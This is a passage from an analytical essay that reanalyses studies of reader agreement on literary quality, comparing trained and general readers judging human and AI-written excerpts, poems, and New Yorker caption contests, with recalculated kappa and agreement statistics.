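The 28 trained readers came from leading American writing programs, and all but one had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA). They also wrote the human texts. For each of 50 well-known authors, three of these readers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a summary of a passage, then wrote the passage in that style in at most 450 words. Three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions. This gave 150 pairs, each with one human excerpt and one "prompted" AI excerpt. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o for each on the author's complete works. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which was paired with each of the three human excerpts, giving another 90 pairs.

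Three trained readers and 19 general readers judged each pair, with 21 general readers for the fine-tuned pairs. The trained readers never included the person who wrote the human text. The general readers came from a pool of 516 college-educated people on the survey site Prolific. Each judgment was a blind forced choice on one of two questions: which excerpt was better written, or which was closer in style to the author's original passage, which readers saw alongside the pair. Readers made 10,920 judgments in all. The raw agreement figures below are calculated from the published kappas and choice shares.

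| Readers | AI text | Question | Chose AI text | Fleiss' kappa | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Prompted | Style | 29% | 0.58 | 83% |
| Trained | Prompted | Quality | 27% | 0.41 | 76% |
| General | Prompted | Style | 51% | 0.10 | 55% |
| General | Prompted | Quality | 57% | 0.08 | 55% |
| Trained | Fine-tuned | Style | 74% | 0.54 | 82% |
| Trained | Fine-tuned | Quality | 58% | 0.67 | 84% |
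| General | Fine-tuned | Style | 80% | 0.26 | 77% |
| General | Fine-tuned | Quality | 70% | 0.12 | 63% |

Converting kappa to raw agreement depends on how the researchers coded the votes, which they don't say. For general readers, the coding can be worked out from how often they chose the fine-tuned AI text on style, which was 80% of the time. If they had split 80 to 20 on every pair, two readers would have agreed about 68% of the time, and any variation between pairs would only raise that. Allowing for panels of 21, raw agreement must have been at least about 67%. If the two texts in each pair had carried arbitrary labels, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa at least 0.34. The published kappa is 0.26, so the researchers must have coded the votes as "human" or "AI".

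The table assumes the same coding throughout. If the trained readers' figures used arbitrary labels instead, their raw agreement would be between about 70% and 84%, still well above the general readers' on every question except style after fine-tuning. That exception is easy to miss in the kappas, because general readers agreed on the style of fine-tuned text as often as trained readers agreed on the quality of prompted text, but the general readers' kappa is 0.26 and the trained readers' is 0.41.

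The difference in panel size doesn't bias the comparison of kappas. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper on the same trained readers, used an earlier pool of 131 general readers with only five to a pair, and these general readers' kappas were just as low, from 0.07 to 0.22. Panel size does affect precision. With three readers per pair, the trained readers' kappas for quality have margins of error of roughly 0.12. Panel size also affects the reliability of a panel's combined vote. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the vote of 19 general readers on the quality of prompted text has a reliability of 0.62, not far below the 0.68 for three trained readers.

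### How agreement rose as the average evened out

Trained readers chose the human text for quality 73% of the time against prompted AI and 42% of the time against fine-tuned AI. Their overall preference was closer to even against fine-tuned AI, but they agreed with each other more. Readers can agree on each pair even when their choices split evenly overall. For example, if all readers prefer the AI text in the same half of the pairs and the human text in the other half, they choose the human text 50% of the time and agree perfectly.

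More generally, let $p_i$ be the share of a large group of readers who would choose the AI text in pair $i$, and $\bar p$ the average over all pairs. Then

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(\bar p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

Agreement above chance can come from a general leaning towards one kind of author, or from readers changing sides together from pair to pair. In comparisons against prompted AI, the trained readers' agreement on quality was about 26 points above chance, and the general leaning accounted for 10 of those points. Against fine-tuned AI, their agreement was 34 points above chance, and the leaning accounted for only one.

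Chakrabarty and Dhillon also give the majority verdicts of the trained panels. Assuming that both papers rest on the same votes, only one set of counts fits all the published figures for quality:

| Three trained readers' verdict | Prompted, 150 pairs | Fine-tuned, 90 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All chose the human text | 75 (50%) | 29 (32%) |
| Two of three chose the human text | 49 (33%) | 5 (6%) |
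| Two of three chose the AI text | 4 (3%) | 17 (19%) |
| All chose the AI text | 22 (15%) | 39 (43%) |

After fine-tuning, the panels were unanimous on three pairs in four, but the unanimous verdicts went both ways.

The rise in kappa from 0.41 to 0.67 exaggerates the change. With human/AI coding, kappa reduces to

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{\bar p\,(1 - \bar p)}$$

so it gives no credit for a shared leaning. When the leaning shrank, the chance term fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and this alone accounts for about two-fifths of the rise. Raw agreement went up by only 7 points, with a margin of error of about 8. The true margin is wider, because each fine-tuned excerpt appeared in three pairs and one that everyone admired could produce three unanimous verdicts. The fine-tuned pairs also covered only 30 of the 50 authors. It is quite possible, then, that trained readers agreed about equally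 often in both conditions. What is beyond doubt is that they agreed far more often than chance in each.

### The argument from expert agreement

It is tempting to conclude that trained readers can see how good a piece of writing is. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose them as judges partly because a good writer is likely to be a good reader, "capable of discerning quality in others' writings." Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

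1. Trained readers, judging blind and separately, choose the same text far more often than chance.
2. Agreement of this kind must come from something in the texts that they all respond to.
3. What they respond to is the quality of the writing.
4. General readers agree less because they perceive quality less reliably, and not because they value other things.

If all four are true, there is a shared standard of literary quality, and trained readers are the better judges of it.

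The figures above establish the first premise, at least for short imitations of famous authors. The second is also hard to deny. Readers didn't know who had written each text, and the texts were in random order. Their written reasons sometimes overlap in detail: two of the three readers who judged an imitation of Tony Tulathimutte objected to the same awkward metaphor about uncooked spaghetti. The researchers picked this example, so it shows only that such overlap occurs. The argument's problems are in its third and fourth premises.

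### Were they only spotting the machine?

Prompted AI writing in 2024 had recognisable habits, including clichés, heavy metaphors and explanations of what a scene had already made clear. Writers who had all learned to dislike these habits would reject the same texts, so their agreement would be evidence about AI models more than about literary quality.

Chakrabarty and colleagues scored the excerpts with Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Trained readers tended to reject prompted excerpts with high Pangram scores, and the density of clichés accounted for 16% of the effect. This analysis adds less than it seems to, because Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts and none of the human ones, so its score was little more than a label for who wrote the text. The estimated effect of the score on quality judgments (−2.01 on the log-odds scale) is almost identical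 to that of the trained readers' preference against AI (−2.02). After the AI models were fine-tuned, Pangram flagged only one of their 30 excerpts (3%), which is far too few to show how readers react to detectable text in that condition.

The vote counts are better evidence against the objection. In 22 of the 150 prompted pairs, all three trained readers chose the AI text. If they had merely favoured human writing at their average rate against each model, that would have happened about five times. Fine-tuned AI had largely lost the familiar habits, and panels voted unanimously for its text more often than for the human text. Obvious mistakes are an unlikely explanation for the unanimous votes, because the researchers had GPT-4o correct grammar and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned excerpts before anyone judged them. Clichés are also a fault in anyone's writing, so a reader who rejects a text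 for them is judging the writing, even if they also reveal that an AI wrote it.

The objection applies much more strongly to an older study. In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues took 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each write a story of similar length from a one-sentence summary of each plot. Ten experts, including professors of creative writing, literary agents and writers with MFAs, judged the 48 stories, with three experts per story. They applied 14 pass/fail tests, such as whether the ending works and whether the story has meaning below the surface. The researchers had based these tests on suggestions from eight other experts. The approach follows the psychologist Teresa Amabile's principle that the most valid measure of creativity is the collective judgment of experts in the field.

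In *Art or Artifice?*, the magazine stories passed 85% of the tests and the models' stories passed between 9% and 30%. Experts' agreement on individual tests, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 and averaged 0.41. The total number of tests a story passed correlated at 0.69 between pairs of experts. *Art or Artifice?* presents this agreement as evidence that the tests are reproducible.

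Most of that agreement, however, could come from the difference in pass rates between the magazine's stories and the machine-written ones. If the experts had passed each story at random, at the published rate for its source, the variance formula above would give an average kappa of 0.40, almost exactly what they achieved. For the test of meaning below the surface, which had one of the two highest kappas, it gives 0.65 against a published 0.66. The experts may well have agreed about individual stories from the same source on some tests, such as originality of theme, but the average shows hardly any sign of this. They also guessed that AI had written more than 80% of the GPT stories, so it is almost impossible to separate their judgments of quality from their recognition of machine writing. By the same calculation, differences between the three models account for only 0.06 of the trained readers'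 0.41 on prompted text, so those readers agreed mostly about particular excerpts.

### Shared schooling

A second objection is that trained readers do respond to the writing, but may agree because they learned the same taste rather than because they perceive quality. All 28 lived in the United States, were between 25 and 35, and had attended a handful of writing programs. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who argues in *The Program Era* that such programs have shaped what American writers produce, first with the slogan "Show, don't tell" and later with "Find your voice". One trained reader, comparing two imitations of Junot Díaz, repeated the first slogan almost word for word, writing that the original and the human version "show, whereas Excerpt 2 tells."

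The trained writers had also just done the exercise they were judging. They had imitated several authors from sample excerpts and style descriptions, so they shared an idea of what the task required. The general readers had no such preparation, although the quality question listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness as criteria for both groups.

Agreement among people who trained together can show that they learned the same lesson, but not that the lesson was true. Their training may have taught them to see something real, just as radiologists from one hospital may read scans alike and be right. A biopsy can show whether the radiologists were right, but no comparable test exists for a paragraph in the style of Annie Ernaux.

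The results for the fine-tuned pairs are further, but limited, evidence against this objection. Readers who merely liked the style of their own schools should have favoured texts by fellow students, yet they chose the AI text 58% of the time. However, at least nine of the 30 authors whose books the researchers used for fine-tuning have MFAs, among them Díaz, Jhumpa Lahiri and George Saunders, so the models may simply have produced better workshop prose than the students did.

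The obvious test would be to give the same pairs to readers with different literary training. Expert poetry panels and professional comedy judges work with other material, so their judgments can't replace that test. In the closest study, six editors, scholars and teachers, some judging in Spanish, compared film synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron with synopses by GPT-4. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) reanalysed that study and four others in *The Reader is the Metric*, and calculated that these experts favoured the AI text in only 13% of comparisons. A dislike of GPT-4's fiction was therefore not limited to American writing programs. But the gap in quality between a prize-winning novelist and GPT-4, a model from 2023, is wide, so the result is little evidence of whether critics from different traditions would agree on more evenly matched pairs.

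### Weaker perception or different taste

Under the fourth premise, general readers see the same quality as trained readers but less clearly, so they should lean the same way by a smaller margin. But when they judged the quality of prompted text, general readers chose the AI's writing 57% of the time, while trained readers chose the human's 73% of the time. Random error can pull a preference towards an even split, but it can't reverse it. Anyone who wants to keep the premise has to say that surface polish misled general readers.

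The readers' explanations give that reply some support. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers praised writing that "flows well" or was easy to follow, while trained readers wrote about narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives. One general reader complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences. But a person who wants clear prose and chooses the clearer text is mistaken only by the trained readers' standard, and the argument is supposed to prove that this standard is the right one.

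Some trained readers felt the same pull. In interviews with 21 of them after the study, one who learned that they had preferred AI texts admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had passed over something more distinctive. Others said they no longer trusted their own judgment. The interviews concentrated on pairs that the AI had won, which would unsettle almost anyone, but the readers' second thoughts still give some reason to doubt that training provides a secure grasp of quality.

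Marco and colleagues treat the differences between readers as real differences in taste. They combined five datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 annotators, and measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, reading difficulty and changes in emotional tone. For each annotator, they trained a separate model to predict which of two texts that person had rated higher, and recorded which features the model relied on. The annotators fell into two clusters. One, mostly general readers, put more weight on sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading, while the other, mostly experts, put more weight on the variety of themes, rhythm and emotional tone. Creative-writing students were divided between the two. The researchers conclude that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification.

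The clusters are weak evidence for that, though it may be right. The datasets differed in their texts as well as their kinds of reader. The largest group of general readers, 68 business students, rated film synopses of about 80 words, while the experts read synopses of about 600 words or complete short stories. Models trained on such different texts could rely on different features even if the readers' tastes were identical. The average vocabulary scores for the short synopses also look wrong. They are −646 for human writers and −239 for the machine, but the measure, as Marco and colleagues define it, can't be negative. Chakrabarty and colleagues had both groups read the same pairs, so their study is much better evidence that the groups differ.

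General readers also don't seem to share a single taste that differs from the trained writers'. If they had all rewarded easy, flowing prose, they would have chosen the same texts, but on prompted excerpts two general readers agreed only 55% of the time, about as often as the readers of random extracts in *LiteraryTaste*. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected this because they considered general readers' tastes diverse.

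The other possible explanation is that the general readers were careless. They earned about $15 an hour, while the trained readers received $75 for every ten quality comparisons. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but most people need well over a minute to read even two 200-word excerpts. Still, nearly all the general readers answered both questions, and on fine-tuned text they agreed 77% of the time about style and 63% about quality, compared with the 50% expected from random clicking. They agreed more about style, where they could see the author's own passage and only had to say which excerpt resembled it more.

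## Agreement on poems

Few studies have people choose between two poems. In most, readers score poems one at a time, so the evidence on how often two people would pick the same poem is largely indirect. The studies described so far add little, because Chung and colleagues mixed their poems with prose extracts and gave no separate figure for the poems, and the *New York Times* quiz included only one poem, which split readers 52 to 48.

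### Direct comparisons

The best direct evidence comes from Spanish verse. Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *PoeLM*, tested a language model that can follow a set metre and rhyme scheme. They took the first lines of 50 published poems and collected four continuations of each. One was the original, by a renowned poet. A volunteer wrote another in about five minutes. The model wrote the other two. One was its top-scoring attempt, and a volunteer picked the other from a shortlist of six. Three native speakers, who knew the basics of formal verse but weren't experts, ranked each set from best to worst.

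The renowned poets beat the volunteers in only 54% of the 150 rankings. Ormazabal and colleagues suggest that lay readers prefer plainer language. The 54% does not measure how far the readers agreed with each other.

The two machine-written versions are more informative. When a volunteer passed over the program's top attempt for another poem, the rankings show how often a second person shared that preference. The volunteer's choice ranked higher 38% of the time and the program's 26%, and in the other 36% of rankings they were the same poem. When the two differed, readers preferred the volunteer's choice in 57 of 96 rankings, or 59%. The margin of error is at least ten points, so the 50% expected by chance is just within range. These pairs were also hard to judge, because one model had written both poems from the same first line and both had made its shortlist.

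### Turning ratings into comparisons

When two people have scored the same poems, their ratings can imply which poem each prefers in a pair. Suppose one reader gives poems A, B and C scores of 6, 4 and 4, and another gives them 4, 2 and 3. They never give a poem the same score, so their exact agreement is zero, but both rank A above B and C. Ten poems give 45 pairs on which to compare two readers' implied choices.

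The pair B and C shows what this method loses. The first reader scored them equally, so there is no implied choice, although a forced choice would have produced one. Such ties are common. If a reader's whole-number scores are roughly bell-shaped with standard deviation $\sigma$, two poems tie with probability of about

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma\sqrt{\pi}}$$

For a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 19% of pairs are tied. Dropping the ties raises agreement, and breaking them by coin toss lowers it.

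The method also leaves out how far apart two scores are, so a 7 against a 1 counts the same as a 5 against a 4. A reader who scored two poems 20 minutes apart may never have compared them. When researchers publish only a correlation between readers, the arcsine conversion used above for stories gives an estimate of agreement, again assuming no ties.

### Panels of experts

Much of the rating evidence on creative work comes from the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Amabile introduced in 1982. Experts in a field rate a set of works independently, without knowing who made them. They get no rubric or definition of creativity, so each applies their own sense of it. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) reports that panels usually have between two and 40 judges, with an average of around ten, and that researchers usually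 accept a reliability of 0.7 or more and often report values between 0.7 and 0.9.

The usual measure for poems is Cronbach's alpha, which is easy to confuse with Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff's measures agreement between individual judges, while Cronbach's measures the reliability of the panel's average rating. That average can therefore be reliable even if the judges often disagree. The figures in the table come from applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse to get the correlation between two judges, then converting that correlation into agreement on a pair of poems.

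| Judges | Reliability of their average | Correlation between two judges | Agreement on a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 66% |
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 52% |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 56% |

A typical panel of ten experts could meet the accepted standard of reliability even if any two of them would pick the same poem only 56% of the time. The technique still serves its purpose, which is to measure the creativity of the works, but readers need to know the size of the panel to judge from its reliability figures how far individuals agree.

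In 2008 James Kaufman and colleagues tested whether novices could replace experts. Ten experts and 106 novices rated the creativity of 205 poems. The novices were inconsistent with one another, and their ratings did not match the experts'. Inconsistency alone probably doesn't explain the mismatch, because even if two novices' ratings correlated at only 0.1, the average of 106 would have a reliability of 0.92. The novices as a group were probably responding to something other than what the experts valued.

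An experiment by Carolyn Lamb and colleagues in 2015 supports the same conclusion. They collected 90 poems: 30 from the magazine *Poetry*, 30 from magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem, and 30 from an online beginners' forum that had received no praise there. Non-experts then rated the poems. Sawicki and colleagues report that the standing of the place of publication had a correlation of −0.33 with the ratings for quality and −0.35 with the ratings for skill. The only clearly positive correlation was with the ratings for novelty, at 0.38. If the readers had no taste in common, the correlations would have been near zero. The readers evidently shared a preference for the beginners' work, and they seem to have found the poems from *Poetry* more unusual without liking them more.

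### Crowds of general readers

*On Elementary Affective Decisions*, a review of research on liking, describes a reanalysis of earlier data on readers' responses to 13 poems and two new studies of the same poems. Agreement between readers was statistically significant on 37 of 40 scales, and very high for liking. The earlier data came from the critic I. A. Richards, who had about 100 literature students write down their impressions of the poems. He concluded that he had received a hundred different verdicts, and the idea that readers of poetry hardly agree at all owes much to him.

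That refutes Richards's conclusion if he meant it literally, but with so many readers, even very slight agreement is statistically significant. When 100 people rate 13 poems, an average correlation of about 0.01 between them is enough, which is equivalent to agreeing on 50.3% of pairs of poems.

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published a much-cited experiment on poems by people and by ChatGPT 3.5. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the public data in *Beauty Is Human*. Participants read ten poems. Five were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, T. S. Eliot and the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky, and five were by ChatGPT in the styles of other poets. Participants rated each poem from 1 to 7 on 14 qualities. The 230 who weren't told who wrote the poems gave ChatGPT's poems an average of 5.30 for overall quality, compared with 4.18 for the human poets' poems.

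Only 77 of these 230 readers rated one poem above all the others. The other two-thirds gave their highest score to at least two poems, so their ratings can't show which one they would have picked.

The published results still allow an estimate of how often two readers would agree. After rating each poem, these participants guessed whether a person or a machine had written it. Chen and colleagues found that each extra point in the rating went with an 11.5-percentage-point higher chance of guessing "human". In the other direction, a poem that a reader guessed was human scored 0.89 points higher. The two slopes share the same covariance, so dividing one by the other gives a ratio of variances, after removing each reader's and each poem's average:

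$$\frac{\text{variance of ratings}}{\text{variance of guesses}} = \frac{0.89}{0.115} \approx 7.7$$

Readers guessed "human" 58% of the time, so the variance of the guesses is at most $0.58 \times 0.42$, or 0.24. The remaining variance in the ratings is then at most about 1.9, a standard deviation of 1.4 points. With that spread and an average lead of 1.12 points for the machine poems, a reader would rate a random machine poem above a random human one about 72% of the time. Two readers would make the same choice in about 60% of such pairs, or somewhat more often if the poems within each group also differed in appeal.

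Readers agreed more about the two groups of poems as wholes. The standard error of the machine's average lead implies that about 79% of readers gave its five poems a higher average score than the other group. Two readers chosen at random would therefore favour the same group about 67% of the time. As with stories by different systems, averaging over several texts hides some of the disagreement about individual texts.

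Readers may disagree about a poem partly because they guess differently about who wrote it. Telling other participants that a named poet, rather than an AI program, had written the poems raised ratings by 0.81 points. But the guesses account for only about a tenth of the remaining variance in ratings, and some of that link may exist because readers assumed that a poem they liked was by a person.

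Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, found a similar link in Czech. They cut existing contemporary poems and nonsense verse at a natural break and had GPT-4.5 write the next stanza, which gave 16 pairs of human and machine continuations. Each of 126 readers rated 16 stanzas on five-point scales. Liking averaged 2.0 for the machine's stanzas and 1.4 for the poets'. The gap was wider when stanzas were grouped by who readers believed had written them, with averages of 2.3 for those believed to be human and 1.0 for those believed to be machine-made, although readers guessed correctly only 45.8% of the time.

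Marklová and colleagues made sure that no reader saw both stanzas of a pair, so the ratings don't show which of the two any reader preferred, even though the pairs look ideal for measuring agreement. The raw data are public, and a reader's ratings could be used to infer choices between stanzas from different poems.

Agreement looks much lower in a July 2026 study, *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry*. Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 people who knew English poetry and had two of them judge each of 140 poems. On five criteria, the two judges gave exactly the same answer between 20.7% (grammar) and 27.1% (literary devices) of the time. Chance agreement would be 20% if judges used the five possible answers equally often.

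However, the question was how likely it was that a machine wrote the poem. A reader can be sure that a machine wrote a poem and still like it, so these figures don't directly measure agreement on preference. Exact agreement is also a strict measure, since it counts "likely" and "very likely" as a mismatch.

Overall, the study's figure for agreement is surprisingly low: the two readers reached the same classification on 35.7% of poems. If the only verdicts were "human" and "AI", as the accuracy results in Biswas and colleagues suggest, random guessing would produce agreement this low in less than one in a thousand studies. The survey never asked for an overall verdict, so the researchers must have derived one from the five criteria, and the 35.7% may count something stricter than a matching verdict.

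### Why did three readers of Arabic poems agree so well?

*Shaer* (Abbas, Fakih and colleagues, October 2026) reported far closer agreement. The paper's system writes classical Arabic verse to a given metre, length and description. Three readers scored 20 poems, five by each of four systems, without knowing which system wrote each poem. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.901 for coherence, 0.758 for meaning, 0.756 for poetic quality and 0.751 for fluency. With only 20 poems, these estimates are imprecise, and the result for poetic quality is compatible with an alpha anywhere from roughly 0.57 to 0.88. Even the bottom of that range is well above the correlation implied for a typical panel of ten experts.

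In *The effects of Chinese Buddhist meditation tradition*, three raters scored participants' poems on four set dimensions and also agreed closely, with ICCs of 0.82 to 0.89. If those describe the average of the three raters, the figures for one rater are 0.60 to 0.73. The paper's figures should be treated with some caution, because it reports a t-statistic of 4.12 for positive emotional expression, while the means and spreads it gives for two groups of writers imply about 8.6.

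The table converts the usable figures to a common scale. All the percentages except the first are estimates that ignore ties.

| Source | Judges | Published figure | Agreement on a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ormazabal and colleagues, two machine versions | Volunteers | 57 of 96 rankings | 59% |
| Porter and Machery's data, machine against human | 230 general readers | Averages of 5.30 and 4.18 | About 60% |
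| Consensual Assessment Technique, usual range | 10 experts | Reliability 0.7 to 0.9 | 56% to 66% |
| *The effects of Chinese Buddhist meditation tradition* | 3 raters | ICC 0.82 to 0.89 | 71% to 85% |
| Abbas and colleagues | 3 of the paper's authors | Alpha 0.751 to 0.901 | 77% to 86% |

Differences in quality between the systems can't be the main reason readers agreed on the Arabic poems, even though a wide range of quality increases agreement on stories. The readers agreed most on coherence, where the systems' averages ranged only from 3.60 to 4.20 out of 5. The averages for poetic quality ranged much more widely, from 2.40 to 4.30. Poems by the same system may have varied more than the systems' averages did, although the researchers had used three language models to pick each system's best five, which should have removed the obvious failures.

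The rubric probably helped readers agree, because it describes every score in words. A 2 for coherence, for example, means "frequent topic shifts and weak overall unity". Whether that description fits a poem is a narrower question than how good the poem is. Agreement in the meditation study was also highest on structural coherence. But definitions alone don't guarantee agreement, as the students who compared stories for psychological depth showed.

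The three poem readers were all native speakers and authors of the paper, and they had worked together on the system. Three of the paper's authors had also graded 1,800 machine-written summaries of poems as pass or fail, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.817, so at least two of the poem readers had practice in applying common standards. Concealing which system wrote a poem prevents favouritism, but it doesn't make colleagues' judgments independent of what they have learned together. The most likely explanation for their agreement is their familiarity with each other's standards, combined with a detailed rubric. Giving the same 20 poems and rubric to three people who don't know each other would test this.

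### Shared and private taste

Researchers in empirical aesthetics, the experimental study of what people find beautiful, distinguish shared taste, the part of a rating that reflects a poem's general appeal, from private taste, one reader's lasting fondness for a particular poem beyond that. To measure both, they ask readers to rate the same poems again later. If two readers' scores correlate at 0.2, and each reader's first and second scores correlate at 0.7, shared taste accounts for 20% of the variation, private taste for 50%, and passing moods and slips for the remaining 30%.

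Studies usually collect only one round of ratings. In *Affinity for Poetry and Aesthetic Appreciation of Joyful and Sad Poems*, 128 native German speakers read each poem twice but rated it only after the second reading. They rated how beautifully it was written separately from how much they liked it, so they could give a poem they admired but didn't enjoy a high score for beauty and a low one for liking. But with only one round of ratings, researchers can't tell whether readers disagree because of private taste or inattention.

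The evidence that private taste exists is better than the evidence of how large it is. In *Beyond the words*, Chaudhuri, Pickering and colleagues (2024) had 96 people rate 36 English poems for creativity and five other qualities, including aesthetic appeal and surprise. Those two qualities predicted creativity ratings more strongly for some readers than for others, depending on their personality, particularly their openness to experience. *Neural substrates of ambiguity and beauty in haiku poetry* summarises research that has also linked haiku ratings to openness, as well as to readers' capacity for mental imagery and their attitudes to ambiguity. These are lasting traits, so some of the disagreement about poems should persist however carefully people read. The same research also found predictors that could produce agreement, such as how vivid a haiku's imagery is. A poem that most readers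 find vivid will tend to win most of its comparisons.

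## Agreement on jokes and cartoon captions

Every week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. Readers send in about 6,000 captions for each cartoon, and an online crowd rates them. Researchers can therefore choose pairs of captions with ratings that are far apart or close together, which was not possible in the studies of stories and poems.

The crowd marks each caption "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny", and the average of these marks decides its rank. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) draws on more than 114 million such ratings from roughly 250 contests, or about 75 per caption. The number per caption varies widely, from a few dozen to a few thousand according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult tests for language models. A caption with only a few dozen ratings could easily have ranked some way higher or lower.

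The ranking also reflects the taste of one magazine's audience. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses both the crowd's ratings and the magazine editors' choice of finalists as separate labels, and rules out treating the crowd's ratings as the truth about what is funny.

### Five experts and two distances in rank

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, asked five experts on the contest, including cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts, to compare captions for 50 cartoons. The experts saw each drawing with two captions at a time and had to pick the funnier one. They judged two pairs per cartoon. The first pair contained the captions the crowd had ranked 1st and 1,000th, and the second contained those ranked 30th and 300th.

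| | 1st against 1,000th | 30th against 300th |
|---|---|---|
| Published agreement rate | 77.28% | 67.68% |
| Agreement without self-matches (calculated) | 71.6% | 59.6% |
| Published Fleiss' kappa | 0.364 | 0.230 |
| Average expert chose the crowd's favourite | 78% | 61.6% |
| Majority of the five chose the crowd's favourite | 84% | 66% |

The published agreement rates are almost certainly too high. With five votes on a pair, the share of vote pairings that match can only be 100%, 60% or 40%, so the average over 50 pairs must be a multiple of 0.4%. It could be 77.2% or 77.6%, but not 77.28% or 67.68%.

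Both figures become possible if the calculation draws two of the five votes at random and allows the same vote to come up twice. One draw in five then compares an expert with themselves, which always counts as a match:

$$P_{\text{published}} = \tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{4}{5}P$$

Solving for $P$ gives 71.6% and 59.6%, both multiples of 0.4%. Five people tossing coins would score 60% by the published method, so a score of 67.68% indicates less agreement than it appears to.

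By the $2P - 1$ rule, the kappas correspond to agreement of 68% and 62%, much closer to the corrected rates than to the published ones. A kappa of 0.230 is slightly higher than 59.6% agreement allows, so something in the calculation remains unexplained. Coding the votes by the crowd's preference doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the published rates would then give kappas of 0.34 and 0.32. Even so, the kappas and the corrected rates both put agreement at around 70% for the distant pairs and 60% for the closer ones.

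The drop of 12 points is probably real, although its margin of error is about 10 points because there were only 50 pairs of each kind. The experts' choices suggest that agreement fell mainly because they shared less of a general leaning towards the crowd's favourite when the two items in a pair were closer in rank. By the same calculation as for the literary excerpts, this leaning contributed about 16 points of the agreement above chance on the distant pairs, but only 3 on the closer pairs. Shared reactions to particular pairs contributed about 6 points on the distant pairs and 7 on the closer ones, as the experts still tended to make the same choices on individual pairs, sometimes against the crowd.

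Even in the distant pairs, both captions ranked fairly high. A caption ranked 1,000th out of 6,000 is in the top fifth, and one ranked 300th is in the top twentieth. Agreement would probably have been higher if the experts had compared the winners with captions from the bottom of the list.

Familiarity may have raised the experts' agreement on the distant pairs. People who follow the contest closely could have remembered some of the top captions, especially any the magazine had printed as finalists. Bob Mankoff, who created the contest and is one of the paper's authors, sided with the crowd more often than any other expert, on 85% of the distant pairs and 68% of the closer ones. Zhou and colleagues did not show the same pairs to ordinary readers, so their results can't separate expertise from long exposure to this one contest.

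### Earlier comparisons

An older study of the contest, *Humor in Collective Discourse* (Radev, Stent and colleagues, 2015), did use general readers. It tested which automatic methods pick out funny captions from the thousands submitted. For each of 50 cartoons, it used 18 captions. Most came from methods such as choosing the most negative caption or the one most similar to the others. The rest were the magazine's three finalists and an "antijoke" from websites that collect deliberately unfunny captions. Seven workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, compared each possible pair. They could choose either caption or answer that both or neither was funny.

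One caption led by at least four votes in 36.9% of comparisons, and by at least three in 53.6%. The paper's total of 15,154 comparisons counts each pair twice, once for each of the two methods involved, so there were about 7,600 different pairs. Radev and colleagues say that random voting would produce a lead of four or more 12.5% of the time, which is correct if every worker picks a caption. If workers chose among all four answers at random, it would happen only 5.7% of the time, because many votes would go to neither caption.

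The workers clearly shared some preferences, but not very strong ones. If all seven had always picked a caption, the published counts would imply raw agreement of between 55% and 66%. The official winners beat their opponents by an average of only 1.78 votes out of seven, even though editors had selected them from thousands of entries and readers had then voted them the best of three. Their opponents included the other finalists, but most were captions that a simple program had picked. The antijokes lost by an average of only 0.09 votes.

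The contest's website has also collected direct comparisons, though rarely. *Spectral Methods for Ranking with Scarce Data* (2020) mentions two contests, each with 29 captions, in which visitors clicked on the funnier of two captions. The paper uses these votes to test a ranking algorithm. Researchers could also use them to measure how often two visitors agree, from pairs ranked close together to pairs ranked far apart.

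Researchers have often derived comparisons of other kinds of joke from scores. *Predicting the Humorousness of Tweets Using Gaussian Process Preference Learning* (2020) used 24,000 tweets from a competition, in which people had scored the funny ones from 1 to 5. Its method learns from pairs, so the researchers first had to convert the scores into preferences. Some tweets had scores from only three people, so one person's opinion could decide which tweet in a pair counted as funnier. In another competition, run by Nabil Hossain and colleagues in 2020, programs had to pick the funnier of two edited versions of a news headline.

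*lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) cites a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.49 for puns, from Sun and colleagues (2022). Tikhonov and Ivanov call this moderate and take it as a sign that annotators disagree substantially about humour. In a balanced forced choice, it would mean about 75% agreement, which is higher than the caption experts reached. But they describe the material only as "pun-related data", so the annotators may have been judging whether a sentence contains a pun, which can be far easier to agree on than which pun is funnier.

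### What does 31.7% agreement mean?

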